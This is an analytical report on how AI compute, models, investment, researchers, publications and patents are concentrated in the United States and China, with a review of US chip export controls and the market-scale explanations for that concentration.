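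Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. At the high end, smuggled chips would have made up most of China's AI compute. Customs records can miss these chips or assign them to a country they passed through, which would understate China's share and overstate the other country's.

Estimates also differ because some count chips and others count computing power. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that uses Epoch AI's customs data, reports that China received about 18 percent of the world's AI chips between 2022 and June 2026 but less than 10 percent of the computing power. The average chip in China was thus about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

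Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits, has about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of the H200. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has a lot of fast memory, which matters when a finished model answers questions, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for that work. H100-equivalents therefore probably understate how much AI China can run, even if they are a reasonable measure of how much it can train.

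Counting data centres is even less informative, because they vary enormously in size. La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos* gives figures for 2025 from Stanford University's AI Index: 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, though each counts as one data centre.

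### The American share of new compute is rising

The October 2026 estimate of 72 percent covers all computing power supplied since 2022, so it may not show changes from year to year. Banyan Hill reports that the United States received 60 to 63 percent of the world's new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. These yearly figures are second-hand, but readers can check them against Epoch AI's own published totals.

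The check depends on how fast the world's supply of computing power has grown. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If 100 units were added in 2024, then 250 were added in 2025 and, at the same growth rate, about 242 in the first half of 2026. Much less was added before 2024, so this estimate assumes 40 units for 2022 and 2023 together. The total is 632 units.

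| Period | New compute worldwide | American share | New American compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024 | 140 units | 61.5% | 86 units |
| 2025 | 250 units | 72% | 180 units |
| First half of 2026 | 242 units | 78% | 189 units |
| Total | 632 units | 72% | 455 units |

The total matches Epoch AI's 72 percent, and changing the assumed 40 units to 0 or 80 moves the result by less than one percentage point. The match makes a serious error in the newsletter's account less likely, but it is not independent confirmation because both sets of figures rely on the same customs data.

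Ownership data support the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that the five large American companies' share of the world's compute rose by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025. The estimate is based mainly on company disclosures and analysts' figures instead of customs records. But some of the increase may reflect a smaller share for other American owners, so it is weaker evidence of a shift between countries than between companies.

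If the yearly figures are right, the share of new compute going to countries other than the United States fell from about 38 percent in 2022–24 to 22 percent in early 2026. The figures do not show how much of the fall was in China's share and how much was in other countries' shares. If China received 10 percent of new compute in early 2026, the remaining countries received 12 percent. If tighter export controls cut China's share to 5 percent, the remaining countries received 17 percent, close to their average since 2022.

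Countries other than the United States received more compute in 2025 than in 2024, even though their share fell. In the units used above, the amount rose from about 38 to 70, an increase of more than 80 percent.

AI can also become more widely used abroad while the American share of computing power rises. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper that presented Epoch AI's cluster data, notes that a cluster's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many clusters are available remotely. For example, a bank in Brazil can use chips in Virginia if it accepts the risk of losing access.

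### Who has the rest

The remaining 18 percent is very unevenly spread. A University of Oxford analysis, described in Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, found that only 33 countries had data centres capable of training or running AI, and that 24 of them had the kind of compute needed to train advanced models. The analysis covered cloud computing, which organisations rent over the internet, so a country outside the 33 might still have private AI chips. But well over 100 countries appear to have no AI data centre from which a local hospital or company could rent computing power.

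If the 31 countries other than the United States and China shared the 18 percent equally, each would have about 0.6 percent of the world's compute. China would have 17 times as much as any of them, and the United States more than 120 times. The real distribution is surely less equal, since Malaysia hosts very large sites.

Published rankings of individual countries need to be read with particular care. Mreža's *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?* reports a ranking that the data-centre company TRG Datacenters made using Epoch AI's cluster list. The ranking lists a combined 79 million H100-equivalents for ten leading countries, including 39.7 million in the United States. It also lists about 23 million for the United Arab Emirates, which would put it far ahead of China.

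These chips cannot all have existed. The whole world had a little over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and about 20 million in April, less than the figure for the Emirates alone. The number could have come from Epoch AI's list, which includes a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with 20 million H100-equivalents expected in 2030, and the second phase of Stargate UAE, with 2.5 million expected in 2029. Together they make 22.5 million, but Stargate UAE is part of the larger campus, so adding the two counts some capacity twice.

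The 20 million figure is itself a forecast that depends on future chips. The Decoder reports that the 15 million H100-equivalents in the world in January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts of power, or at most about 1.5 million per gigawatt. At that rate, a 5-gigawatt campus would hold 7.5 million. Reaching Epoch AI's 20 million would require chips more than two and a half times as efficient, and its researchers call the figure a very rough estimate based on the campus's stated power and completion year.

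Plans do show where new centres of compute might appear. The same list includes sites of about 5.1 million H100-equivalents each in South Korea, planned for 2028, and Saudi Arabia, planned for 2031. It also includes a site of 1.3 million in France, planned for 2028, with Mistral among its expected users. Together, the three sites would transform the distribution if they were running today, but each may be a modest share of the world's compute by the time it opens, because the world's supply is growing so fast. More than three-quarters of all the compute supplied since 2022 arrived after the start of 2025, according to the calculation above.

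### How concentrated compute is

Economists often summarise shares, such as countries' shares of computing power, with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, here called the concentration index. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares. It runs from near 0, when computing power is spread evenly among many countries, to 10,000, when one country has all of it. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones.

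For the customs estimate, if the remaining 18 percent is split among 18 countries with 1 percent each, the index is 72² + 10² + 18 × 1² = 5,184 + 100 + 18 = 5,302. If those 18 countries are counted as a single bloc, the index is 5,184 + 100 + 324 = 5,608, so the assumption about the remainder makes little difference.

The American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 is 78 percent. If China received 10 percent and twelve other countries 1 percent each, the index is 6,084 + 100 + 12 = 6,196. If China received 5 percent and seventeen others 1 percent each, it is 6,126. New compute in 2022–24 was much less concentrated. The American share was 62 percent, so the index is 3,972 if China received 10 percent and 28 other countries 1 percent each, and only 4,262 if China received 20 percent and eighteen others 1 percent each.

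If the United States and China each had half of the world's compute, the index would be 5,000. It is 5,302 because the United States has most of the compute, and the American share alone contributes 5,184 points, or 98 percent of the total. Compute is therefore poor evidence that the world is divided between two equal powers. China has much more compute than any middle power is likely to have, but less than all the other countries outside the United States combined.

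### What would settle the trend

A better test of whether other countries are falling behind would be a yearly record of new computing power that listed the country each data centre is in, the nationality of the company that owns the chips and the nationality of the customers who use them. If the share used by customers from outside the United States and China fell year after year, other countries would be falling behind in computing power, even if Malaysia and the Emirates had many new data centres. If that share held steady or rose, the growing American share of chips would mainly mean that the rest of the world was renting more from American companies.

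Epoch AI's customs data, once broken down by year and country, could show where computing power is located, and its ownership data could show who owns much of it. Information about customers is the hardest to get, but an American rule issued on 16 November 2026 may produce some. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies compute equivalent to more than roughly 760 H100s, and officials may treat a data centre as violating the rule if it refuses to answer questions about its customers. The US Commerce Department could therefore learn how much compute Chinese companies rent, though it has little reason to publish that information or to collect it for French or Indian companies.

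American officials are also interested in technology that reports a chip's location. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) discusses it with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who has studied whether it could expose smuggling. Location checks might correct the customs figures for chips that smugglers moved after delivery, but they would not show that a customer in Shenzhen was using a chip in Johor.

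## What models, money, researchers and publications show

AI depends on more than chips, so analysts also count the models each country produces, the money its companies raise, the researchers who work there and the papers they publish. Depending on the measure, the United States and China together account for between about 40 percent and nearly all of the world total. Which of the two is ahead also varies.

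### Models

*Artificial Intelligence* groups frontier models by their developers' nationality and calculates a concentration index for each year. The index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally productive countries that would have the same score. That number fell from 3.4 to 1.8.

The 2026 value covers only 23 models released through July, and the study calls it provisional. In 2025, the last complete year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American organisations released 68. Those shares are about 48 and 41 percent, and their squares add up to about 4,040 points before rounding. The other 17 models could add at most 107 points, if they all came from one country. The index for 2025 was therefore between about 4,040 and 4,150, and more than half of the rise since 2023 comes from the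 first seven months of 2026.

If each of the 23 models counts for one country, the only split that gives the 2026 value of 5,539 is 16 models from one country, 6 from a second and 1 from a third: (16² + 6² + 1²) ÷ 23² × 10,000 = 5,539. If the first country had released two fewer models and the second two more, the index would have been 4,934. The jump in 2026 thus comes mostly from one country pulling ahead of the second.

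The sample of 23 models is weak evidence that the rest of the world lost ground. Other countries produced about a tenth of the models in 2025, and if their share had stayed the same, a sample of that size would contain one or none of their models about 30 percent of the time. The rise between 2023 and 2025 is better evidence of concentration, because the study counted more than 120 models in each of those years.

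The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), instead puts the United States first, with 50 notable models in 2025 to China's 30. South Korea is third with five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom have one each.

Both counts use data from Epoch AI but include different models. For the notable list, Epoch AI's researchers pick models by hand for reasons such as advancing the state of the art, historical significance or frequent citation. That list has 95 models for 2025, compared with 164 in the other sample. The longer list has 49 more Chinese models but only 18 more American ones, which puts China first. The two lists differ much less on concentration. Stanford HAI's counts give an index of about 3,800, not far below the other study's value for 2025, because the index does not depend on which of the two countries is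 ahead.

When only models above a minimum amount of training compute are counted, whether a country such as France appears depends on the minimum chosen. Epoch AI also keeps a list of models trained with more than 10²³ operations, which Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* describes as costing hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Many companies and universities in France or South Korea could afford that. At 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, Schwab and colleagues found no developer in any middle power.

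Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training compute of all notable models from each country, which gives larger models more weight. The United States and China account for nearly all of this compute. Korean and French models make up a noticeable share of the number of models but almost none of the compute. However, the totals include only models with a compute estimate, and several leading American developers no longer disclose the details needed for reliable estimates.

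A simple count also favors companies that release models often. OpenAI had 19 models on the notable list for 2025 and the Chinese company Alibaba had 11. South Korea's third place depends largely on LG, whose research arm had four. If LG had skipped a year, South Korea might have looked much like France, even with the same engineers and laboratories. The count also doesn't measure how far the best French or Korean model is behind the best American one.

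### Money

Private investment is far more lopsided. AI companies in the United States received $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and companies in China received $12.4 billion. The United Kingdom was third with $5.9 billion, followed by France with $4.4 billion, Canada with $4.3 billion, India with $4.1 billion and Germany with $3.9 billion. South Korea was twelfth with $1.8 billion. The United States and China together received 87 percent of the world's $344.7 billion, but the United States alone received 83 percent. China's share was 4 percent, much closer to the United Kingdom's 2 percent than to the American share.

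The gap grew in 2025. Investment rose by 160 percent in the United States, 32 percent in China and 7 percent in Europe. These growth rates imply that countries other than the United States and China together had about $32 billion of investment in 2024, or 21 percent of the total. In 2025 their investment rose by more than 40 percent, to about $46 billion, but their share fell to 13 percent. Computing power followed the same pattern.

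These figures cover financing such as venture capital and private equity for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They leave out what Google, Alibaba and Samsung spend on AI from their own revenue. A few deals also make up much of the total. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round, nearly as much as all companies outside the United States and China raised that year. Anthropic's $13 billion round was larger than China's total.

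Newly funded AI companies are less concentrated in the United States and China than AI investment is. Of the 3,499 that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, 1,953 were American, 172 British, 161 Chinese and 108 Indian. Countries other than the United States and China had 40 percent of the companies but only 13 percent of the money. Founders there seem to find it much easier to start AI companies than to raise the billions of dollars that frontier models require.

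The comparison with China is less reliable because private investment data exclude the Chinese government's money. Much of that money goes through guidance funds, which the state sets up to earn a return and support its industrial priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investors put $131.8 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2013 and 2025, so the state may have been the larger source of capital. American private investment since 2013 was 5.7 times China's private total, but would be only about 2.4 times the two Chinese amounts combined. The second ratio is rough because the periods differ and some deals may be counted twice.

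Chinese state money probably does not close the gap for 2025. China would have needed another $273 billion that year to match American private investment, and its guidance funds spent an average of less than $8 billion a year. They may have spent much more in recent years, but to close the gap they would have had to spend more in 2025 alone than their estimated total over 24 years. The American government also spends money on AI, though less. Its AI contracts and grants totaled about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

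Dollar totals also don't reflect differences in cost. An engineer in Bangalore or Hangzhou usually earns less than one in San Francisco, so the same investment pays for more work. But imported Nvidia chips are no cheaper in India, and a company training large models may spend more on chips than on staff.

### Researchers

Winter-Levy and Leicht say that the United States and China employ 70 percent of the world's top machine learning researchers. This claim could come from either of two sets of figures, which both define a top researcher as someone whose paper was accepted at NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious AI conference.

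The think tank MacroPolo, which has since closed, developed the method. Its *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats authors at the 2022 conference, which accepted about a quarter of submissions, as roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers. MIT Technology Review (2024) reports from these data that 28 percent of them worked in China. If another 42 percent worked in the United States, the two countries' total would be 70 percent. The Economist later applied the method to a random sample of 600 papers from the December 2025 conference and found about 37 percent of researchers in Chinese organisations and 32 percent in American ones, or 69 percent together.

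If the total was 70 percent in 2022, the two countries' combined share has barely changed, and China's gain has come from the United States' share. That would differ from the trend in investment, where other countries' share fell sharply.

Top AI researchers outside China and the United States are spread across many countries. The Economist's ranking lists 2,152 top researchers in China and 1,810 in the United States. South Korea is third with 244, about 4 percent of the total. Britain has 230, Germany 210, Singapore 157, Canada 140, France 103, India 28 and Brazil 3.

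Where people work can be very different from where they trained. The Economist and MacroPolo use the country of a researcher's first degree as a measure of origin:

| NeurIPS authors, 2025 | First degree | Current workplace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | about 50% | 37% | −13 points |
| United States | 12% | 32% | +20 points |
| All other countries | about 38% | 31% | −7 points |

The United States relies heavily on people who studied elsewhere. About 35 percent of authors at American institutions earned their first degree in China, the same share as earned it in the United States. Other countries lose more talent than they attract, but they still employ nearly a third of top researchers, which is much larger than their share of investment.

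Fewer of these researchers now leave home. MacroPolo found that nearly all researchers with Indian first degrees were working abroad in 2019, but a fifth were in India by 2022. The Economist reports that the share of Chinese graduates who remained in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 68 percent in 2025. But those who have already settled in the United States tend to stay. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, followed up a sample of Chinese-born authors who worked in the United States in 2019 and found that 87 percent were still there six years later.

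Stanford HAI also finds that the United States' net gain of AI authors and inventors peaked in 2022 and was 92 percent lower by 2025. India, Canada and Germany still lost more people than they gained. The data leave out China, so they cannot show whether researchers who once would have gone to the United States now go to China.

A country's position can change greatly depending on how broadly talent is defined. In Stanford HAI's data on AI authors and inventors, India has 50,460 people, which places it second outside China, behind the United States with 220,520 and just ahead of Germany. Yet India has fewer top researchers at NeurIPS than the Netherlands. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI* (2025) uses MacroPolo's data to report that 35 percent of the top 2 percent of researchers in 2019 came from the United States. The American share of the broader group of NeurIPS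 authors that year was 20 percent.

NeurIPS papers are an imperfect guide to who can build frontier models. The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and more than 5,000 in 2025, so being a "top" researcher by this measure has become less exclusive. The Economist notes that Chinese academics may need conference papers for promotion, while many leading American researchers work in secretive companies. Its figures could therefore overstate China's position in frontier research. But Chinese companies do not seem to depend on researchers returning from abroad. The Hoover Institution (2026) examined 356 authors of papers by the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found that more than half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China.

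### Papers and patents

Publications are the most widely spread of these indicators. In 2024, China produced 17.8 percent of English-language AI publications, Europe 11.1 percent, India 7.6 percent, the United States 7.3 percent and the rest of the world 17.1 percent, according to Stanford HAI. The database had no country for the other 39.3 percent.

If we leave out the papers without a country, China has 29 percent, Europe 18 percent, and India and the United States 12 percent each. The United States and China together have 41 percent and all other countries 59 percent. This assumes that the papers without a country are distributed like the others, which may be wrong. China's true share could be as low as 18 percent if none of those papers were Chinese and as high as 57 percent if all of them were. A change in the database's coverage could therefore move China's share by several points even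 if Chinese researchers published as before.

A count of papers gives equal weight to minor and major results. Among the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, the number with American authors fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while the number with Chinese authors rose from 33 to 41. The two countries' combined total fell from 97 to 87. The number with Australian authors rose from 6 to 14. A paper with authors in several countries counts once for each, so these figures add up to more than 100, and some of Australia's gain may come from joint work with American or Chinese researchers.

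Patents are much more concentrated. China received 74.2 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States 12.1 percent, while Europe received 3 percent and India 0.4 percent. But patent laws vary, and having many patents doesn't necessarily mean having much influence. When later patents cited AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, 52 percent of the citations went to US patents and 30 percent to Chinese ones. South Korea has the most AI patents relative to its population, with 14.3 per 100,000 people, about twice China's rate.

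Patents can also be used to test whether other countries' work is dividing into an American and a Chinese camp. Stanford HAI compared the technical fields in which each country patents with those of the United States and China, and scored the overlap from 0 to 1. Most countries overlapped heavily with both, and somewhat more with the United States. India and Australia scored close to 0.8 with each. Denmark was the least similar to either, at 0.52 with the United States and 0.45 with China, because many of its AI patents concern wind power and other energy technology.

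This is evidence against a split into two research camps, at least in the choice of subjects. American and Chinese inventors work on many of the same problems, so a country can move closer to both at once. But the scores combine patents from 2010 to 2024, so they would barely show a split that began in the last two or three years. They also don't measure whose chips or models an Indian inventor uses.

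### Why composite rankings disagree

A composite ranking combines several indicators into one score. Its makers first put each indicator on a common scale, often by giving the leading country 100 points and the others points in proportion. They then multiply each indicator's points by a weight and add up the results. The weights are a judgement about what matters, and nobody can prove from data that a dollar of investment should count for more than a published paper.

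In a ranking based only on two of Stanford HAI's indicators, private investment in 2025 and publications in 2024, the United States would score 100 for investment and 41 for publications, and China would score 4 and 100. With equal weights, the United States would rank first by 70.5 to 52, but China would rank first if publications had more than about 62 percent of the weight.

The choice of scale can matter as much as the weights. Suppose a ranking gives equal weight to investment and notable models. South Korea gets 10 points for its five models and 0.6 for investment, an average of 5.3. France gets 2 for models and 1.5 for investment, an average of about 1.8. But with the same data and weights, averaging each country's ranks instead of its points puts France ahead, because France is fourth in investment and joint fourth in models, while South Korea is twelfth in investment and third in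 models.

A country's rank can also change even if its AI industry doesn't, because the makers of a ranking may add an indicator, obtain better data or start dividing by population. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI authors and inventors per person in Stanford HAI's data, though neither is near the top in total numbers. One more model would have put France alone in fourth place on the list of notable models. A country can also rank high and still be far behind the leader. The United Kingdom is third in private investment, with about one forty-eighth of the American amount.

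The separate indicators are more useful for judging whether other countries are falling behind, because those countries have a substantial share of published research and trained people but a much smaller share of investment and finished models. Educating more researchers may therefore do little to help a country whose graduates cannot find the money and computing power to train large models at home.

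| Indicator | Share of the United States and China together | Trend | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025 | 90% | More concentrated since 2023 | Counts small and large models equally |
| Notable models, Stanford HAI, 2025 | About 84% | Fewer models from all major regions than in 2024 | Depends on which models researchers consider notable |
| Private investment, 2025 | 87% | Up from about 79% in 2024 | Omits state funds and companies' own spending |
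| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 60% | Total number up 71%; change in share unknown | Counts a tiny company the same as OpenAI |
| Top researchers by workplace, 2025 | 69% | China up since 2022; total perhaps flat | Misses researchers who do not publish |
| Publications with a known country, 2024 | 41% | American share of all papers down 3 points | No country for 39% of papers |
| Patents granted, 2024 | 86% | Up since 2015, because of China | Rewards quantity, and patent laws differ |

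## Whether rivalry or market scale drives the concentration

If the United States and China had been on friendly terms since 2020, Washington would have had little reason to restrict chip sales to China, and Chinese companies would probably have bought many more Nvidia chips. France or Brazil would not necessarily have more computing power today. Chipmakers cannot expand production quickly, so the extra Chinese purchases might have left fewer chips for everyone else.

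The customs estimate of compute supplied since 2022 gives the United States 72 percent, China 10 percent and all other countries 18 percent. If Chinese companies had bought another 10 percent of the world's compute in place of American companies, the shares would be 62, 20 and 18 percent. The concentration index would be about 4,260 instead of 5,300, but the other countries' share would be the same. Export controls on China can thus concentrate compute in the United States without leaving third countries any further behind.

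The rivalry could still hold those countries back if Washington limited their purchases too, for fear that the chips would end up serving China. Commercial scale alone could also widen the gap, because the richest companies can buy the most chips. The rivalry might instead narrow the gap if each side tries to win partners by offering them technology on good terms. All three effects can occur at once, so it matters how large each has been.

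### Controls on chip sales

According to the think tank CNAS (2025), the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China as early as 2019 and sales of AI chips in 2022. It tightened the chip controls in November 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it aimed to limit China's ability to modernise its military.

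The controls also applied to countries that were not American adversaries. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Lennart Heim of RAND explains that in 2023 Washington began requiring licences for chips going to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and several other countries. Microsoft then needed a licence for every shipment to a data centre in the Emirates. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that about 40 countries, including China, were on the list by November 2026. The Gulf states are the clearest example of the rivalry restricting third countries' purchases. Most middle powers, including France and India, could still buy chips without a licence.

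The Biden administration tried to change that in January 2025, in its last week, with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted the whole world into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Limits on advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Canada, France and Germany | None |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India and Saudi Arabia | No licence for orders of up to about 1,700 chips; above that, a cap of about 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington |
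| Bottom | China and other countries under an American arms embargo | No sales |

Companies that met strict security requirements could get around the country caps because their chips did not count against the host country's cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). An approved company from a middle-tier country could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 chips over two years, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An approved company from the top tier could put up to 7 percent of its worldwide compute in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States and no more than a quarter outside the top tier, as Pascal and Hwang explain.

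An American cloud company with 2 million H100-equivalents, for example, would have had to keep at least 1 million in the United States. It could have placed up to 500,000 in the middle tier, with at most 140,000 of those in India. An Indian company without approved status would have had to share a national cap of 50,000 H100s with every other unapproved buyer. All 50,000 together could still train a model at California's threshold for a frontier model in about two months, but the compute needed for the best models keeps rising.

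The rule therefore favoured large American cloud companies over local ones. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, thought the big companies would easily get approval because they had the lawyers and security certificates, but doubted that a small cloud company in Nepal would. The host, Jordan Schneider, suggested that Brunei would have to rent from Amazon instead of building its own system. But the analyst Dylan Patel pointed out that the chips denied to the middle tier could not all go to the United States and its allies, which were short of data-centre space. The rule might have reduced total chip sales as well as redirecting them.

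Supporters of the AI diffusion rule wanted concentration. The White House said the United States must not "offshore this critical technology" and wanted to keep frontier training at home. Anthropic told the government that the rule would help America "solidify and grow its global lead" by keeping powerful AI infrastructure out of China's reach. Critics doubted that the rule would work, and Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* predicted that it would weaken America's lead.

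The Commerce Department withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so nobody found out who was right. The department formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and said it had "never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The caps therefore cannot explain why compute was so concentrated in 2025. At most, some investors may have delayed projects early that year because they expected the caps to apply.

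### What replaced the rule

The United States went eighteen months without a new global system for AI chip exports. In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted one whose requirements depended on the size of each project. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have had to negotiate with Washington. The department withdrew the draft in March.

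In January 2026 the United States made some chip sales to China easier. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review licence applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming they will deny them. The conditions still put American buyers first. According to the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. Sellers must also certify that production for China will not use factory capacity that American customers need.

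The day after the bureau released that rule, President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on advanced chips that enter the United States bound for customers elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Chips for China would normally incur the tariff because they must be tested in the United States before export, while chips shipped directly from Taiwan to France would avoid it.

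The rule of 19 November 2026 affects third countries more directly. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of compute abroad, but it also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that officials can add more countries. The rule exempts buyers in the five countries if they or their parent companies are headquartered in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the seller only has to report such a sale.

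A Malaysian cloud company now needs an American licence to buy chips that Microsoft can install in Malaysia without one. Malaysia might receive as many chips as before, but American companies could own more of them. The rule also hurts some chip designers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israeli designers without prior approval face immediate disruption, because factories anywhere need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips to them. In both cases the rivalry holds third countries back, but these effects are too recent to have caused the existing gap.

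### What scale can explain without rivalry

The largest American technology companies spent more than $400 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2025, according to the consulting firm BCG (2026), while their Chinese counterparts spent $63 billion. BCG expects the American total to exceed $800 billion in 2026. Much of this spending is a response to demand from customers, who have signed contracts worth more than $1.4 trillion in future revenue with the three largest American cloud companies.

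Even without rivalry between the United States and China, large companies would have an advantage because the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people use it. If a model costs $1 billion to train and has 500 million users, the training costs $2 per user. A company with 10 million users would have to recover $100 per user for an equally good model. *Artificial Intelligence* reviews earlier research in which economists have found similar advantages of scale in compute, data and talent, which push the market for general AI models toward a few companies.

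Europe is a good test of whether rivalry drives the concentration, because countries such as France and Germany have never faced American limits on ordinary purchases of AI chips. In data from the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, the European Union's share of known AI cluster capacity still fell from about 9 percent in September 2022, just before the first chip controls, to 4 percent in July 2025. From October 2023 to December 2024, known capacity grew about 2.7-fold in the EU, 5.6-fold in the United States and 6.5-fold in China, which did face American limits.

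In the same data, the American share was already rising before the controls, from 40 percent in January 2020 to 49 percent in September 2022, and then rose faster, to 69 percent by July 2025. The controls may not explain the faster rise, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after Washington announced them, and American companies then began to buy chips on a much larger scale. The shares are rough, because the list is incomplete, especially for China, and a single large site can move a region's share by several points.

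BCG's figures on data centres of all kinds support the same conclusion. At the end of 2025, China had 31 gigawatts of capacity, about 60 percent as much as the United States, but BCG cites an estimate that it had only one-eighth as much AI compute. Export controls would explain that gap. But the EU had 12 gigawatts, about a quarter of the American total, and only 6 percent as much capacity as the United States on the Federal Reserve's list of AI clusters. These counts are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a region can have far fewer AI chips than its data centres would imply even if nobody restricts its purchases.

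The causes of Europe's shortage of money for chips predate the AI rivalry between the United States and China. Google, Amazon and Meta pay for much of their AI spending with income from advertising, online shopping and cloud services, and Europe never produced internet companies of that size. Winter-Levy and Leicht cite this history as a warning, but it is also evidence about the cause of the shortage, since American companies had won the European internet market well before Washington saw China as a rival in AI.

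Energy explains less of the concentration. Cheap electricity may lead a company to build in Texas instead of Germany, but JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) finds that China has an energy advantage over the United States and that the gap is growing. If electricity mattered most, China would be ahead in AI compute.

American spending may be partly a response to China. The Trump administration has sped up permits for data centres and power plants, and it justifies its AI policy as a way to win a race. That support probably makes construction cheaper and faster. But Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also compete with one another for the same customers. If Google cut its budget by half, it would lose business to Microsoft long before it lost any to a Chinese company, since Chinese cloud companies sell very little in the United States. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the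 spending would disappear without the rivalry with China.

The timing also suggests that scale is the main cause. The American share of the world's new compute barely changed from 2022 to 2024, although Washington introduced and then tightened its chip controls in that period. The share rose in 2025 and the first half of 2026. China's loss of access to some chips may explain part of that rise. But Washington put no new limits on most third countries in those eighteen months, while the largest American companies were on course to double their spending.

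### How competition for customers spreads AI

Rivalry with China helped motivate the Diffusion Rule, and fear of losing customers to China later helped end it. Nvidia, AMD and governments in the middle tier argued that the caps would push countries toward Chinese suppliers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI. The European Commission complained that the rule would give dozens of countries second-class status.

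The Trump administration then began to promote exports. The White House's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (July 2025) calls for American AI to be "adopted worldwide". Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) describes the purpose as supplying allies with American technology and countering China. The Commerce Department launched the programme that October. Groups of companies can propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, servers, models, security software and cloud services, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies* reports that officials added plans for a World Bank fund and a US Tech Corps, among other measures, at a summit in India in February 2026.

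It is too early to say how much AI the programme will spread. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* doubts that companies will be enthusiastic, because they rarely build infrastructure for one particular application, as the order seems to require. It expects the programme to appeal most to companies that need export licences, since they could get licences faster through it.

Some export deals also add to American compute. According to Tom's Hardware, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had to match every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar in the United States. Under these deals, the Gulf countries gain compute in absolute terms, but the United States gains as much.

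Chinese companies compete mainly on price. According to BCG, the best Chinese model in May 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, cost $1.71 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), while the best American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, cost $11.25. Most leading Chinese models are also open-weight, and by late 2025 users had downloaded Chinese open models more often than American ones. China is the main trading partner of 78 countries in the Global South, which means many governments already know its companies as suppliers of ports, roads and loans.

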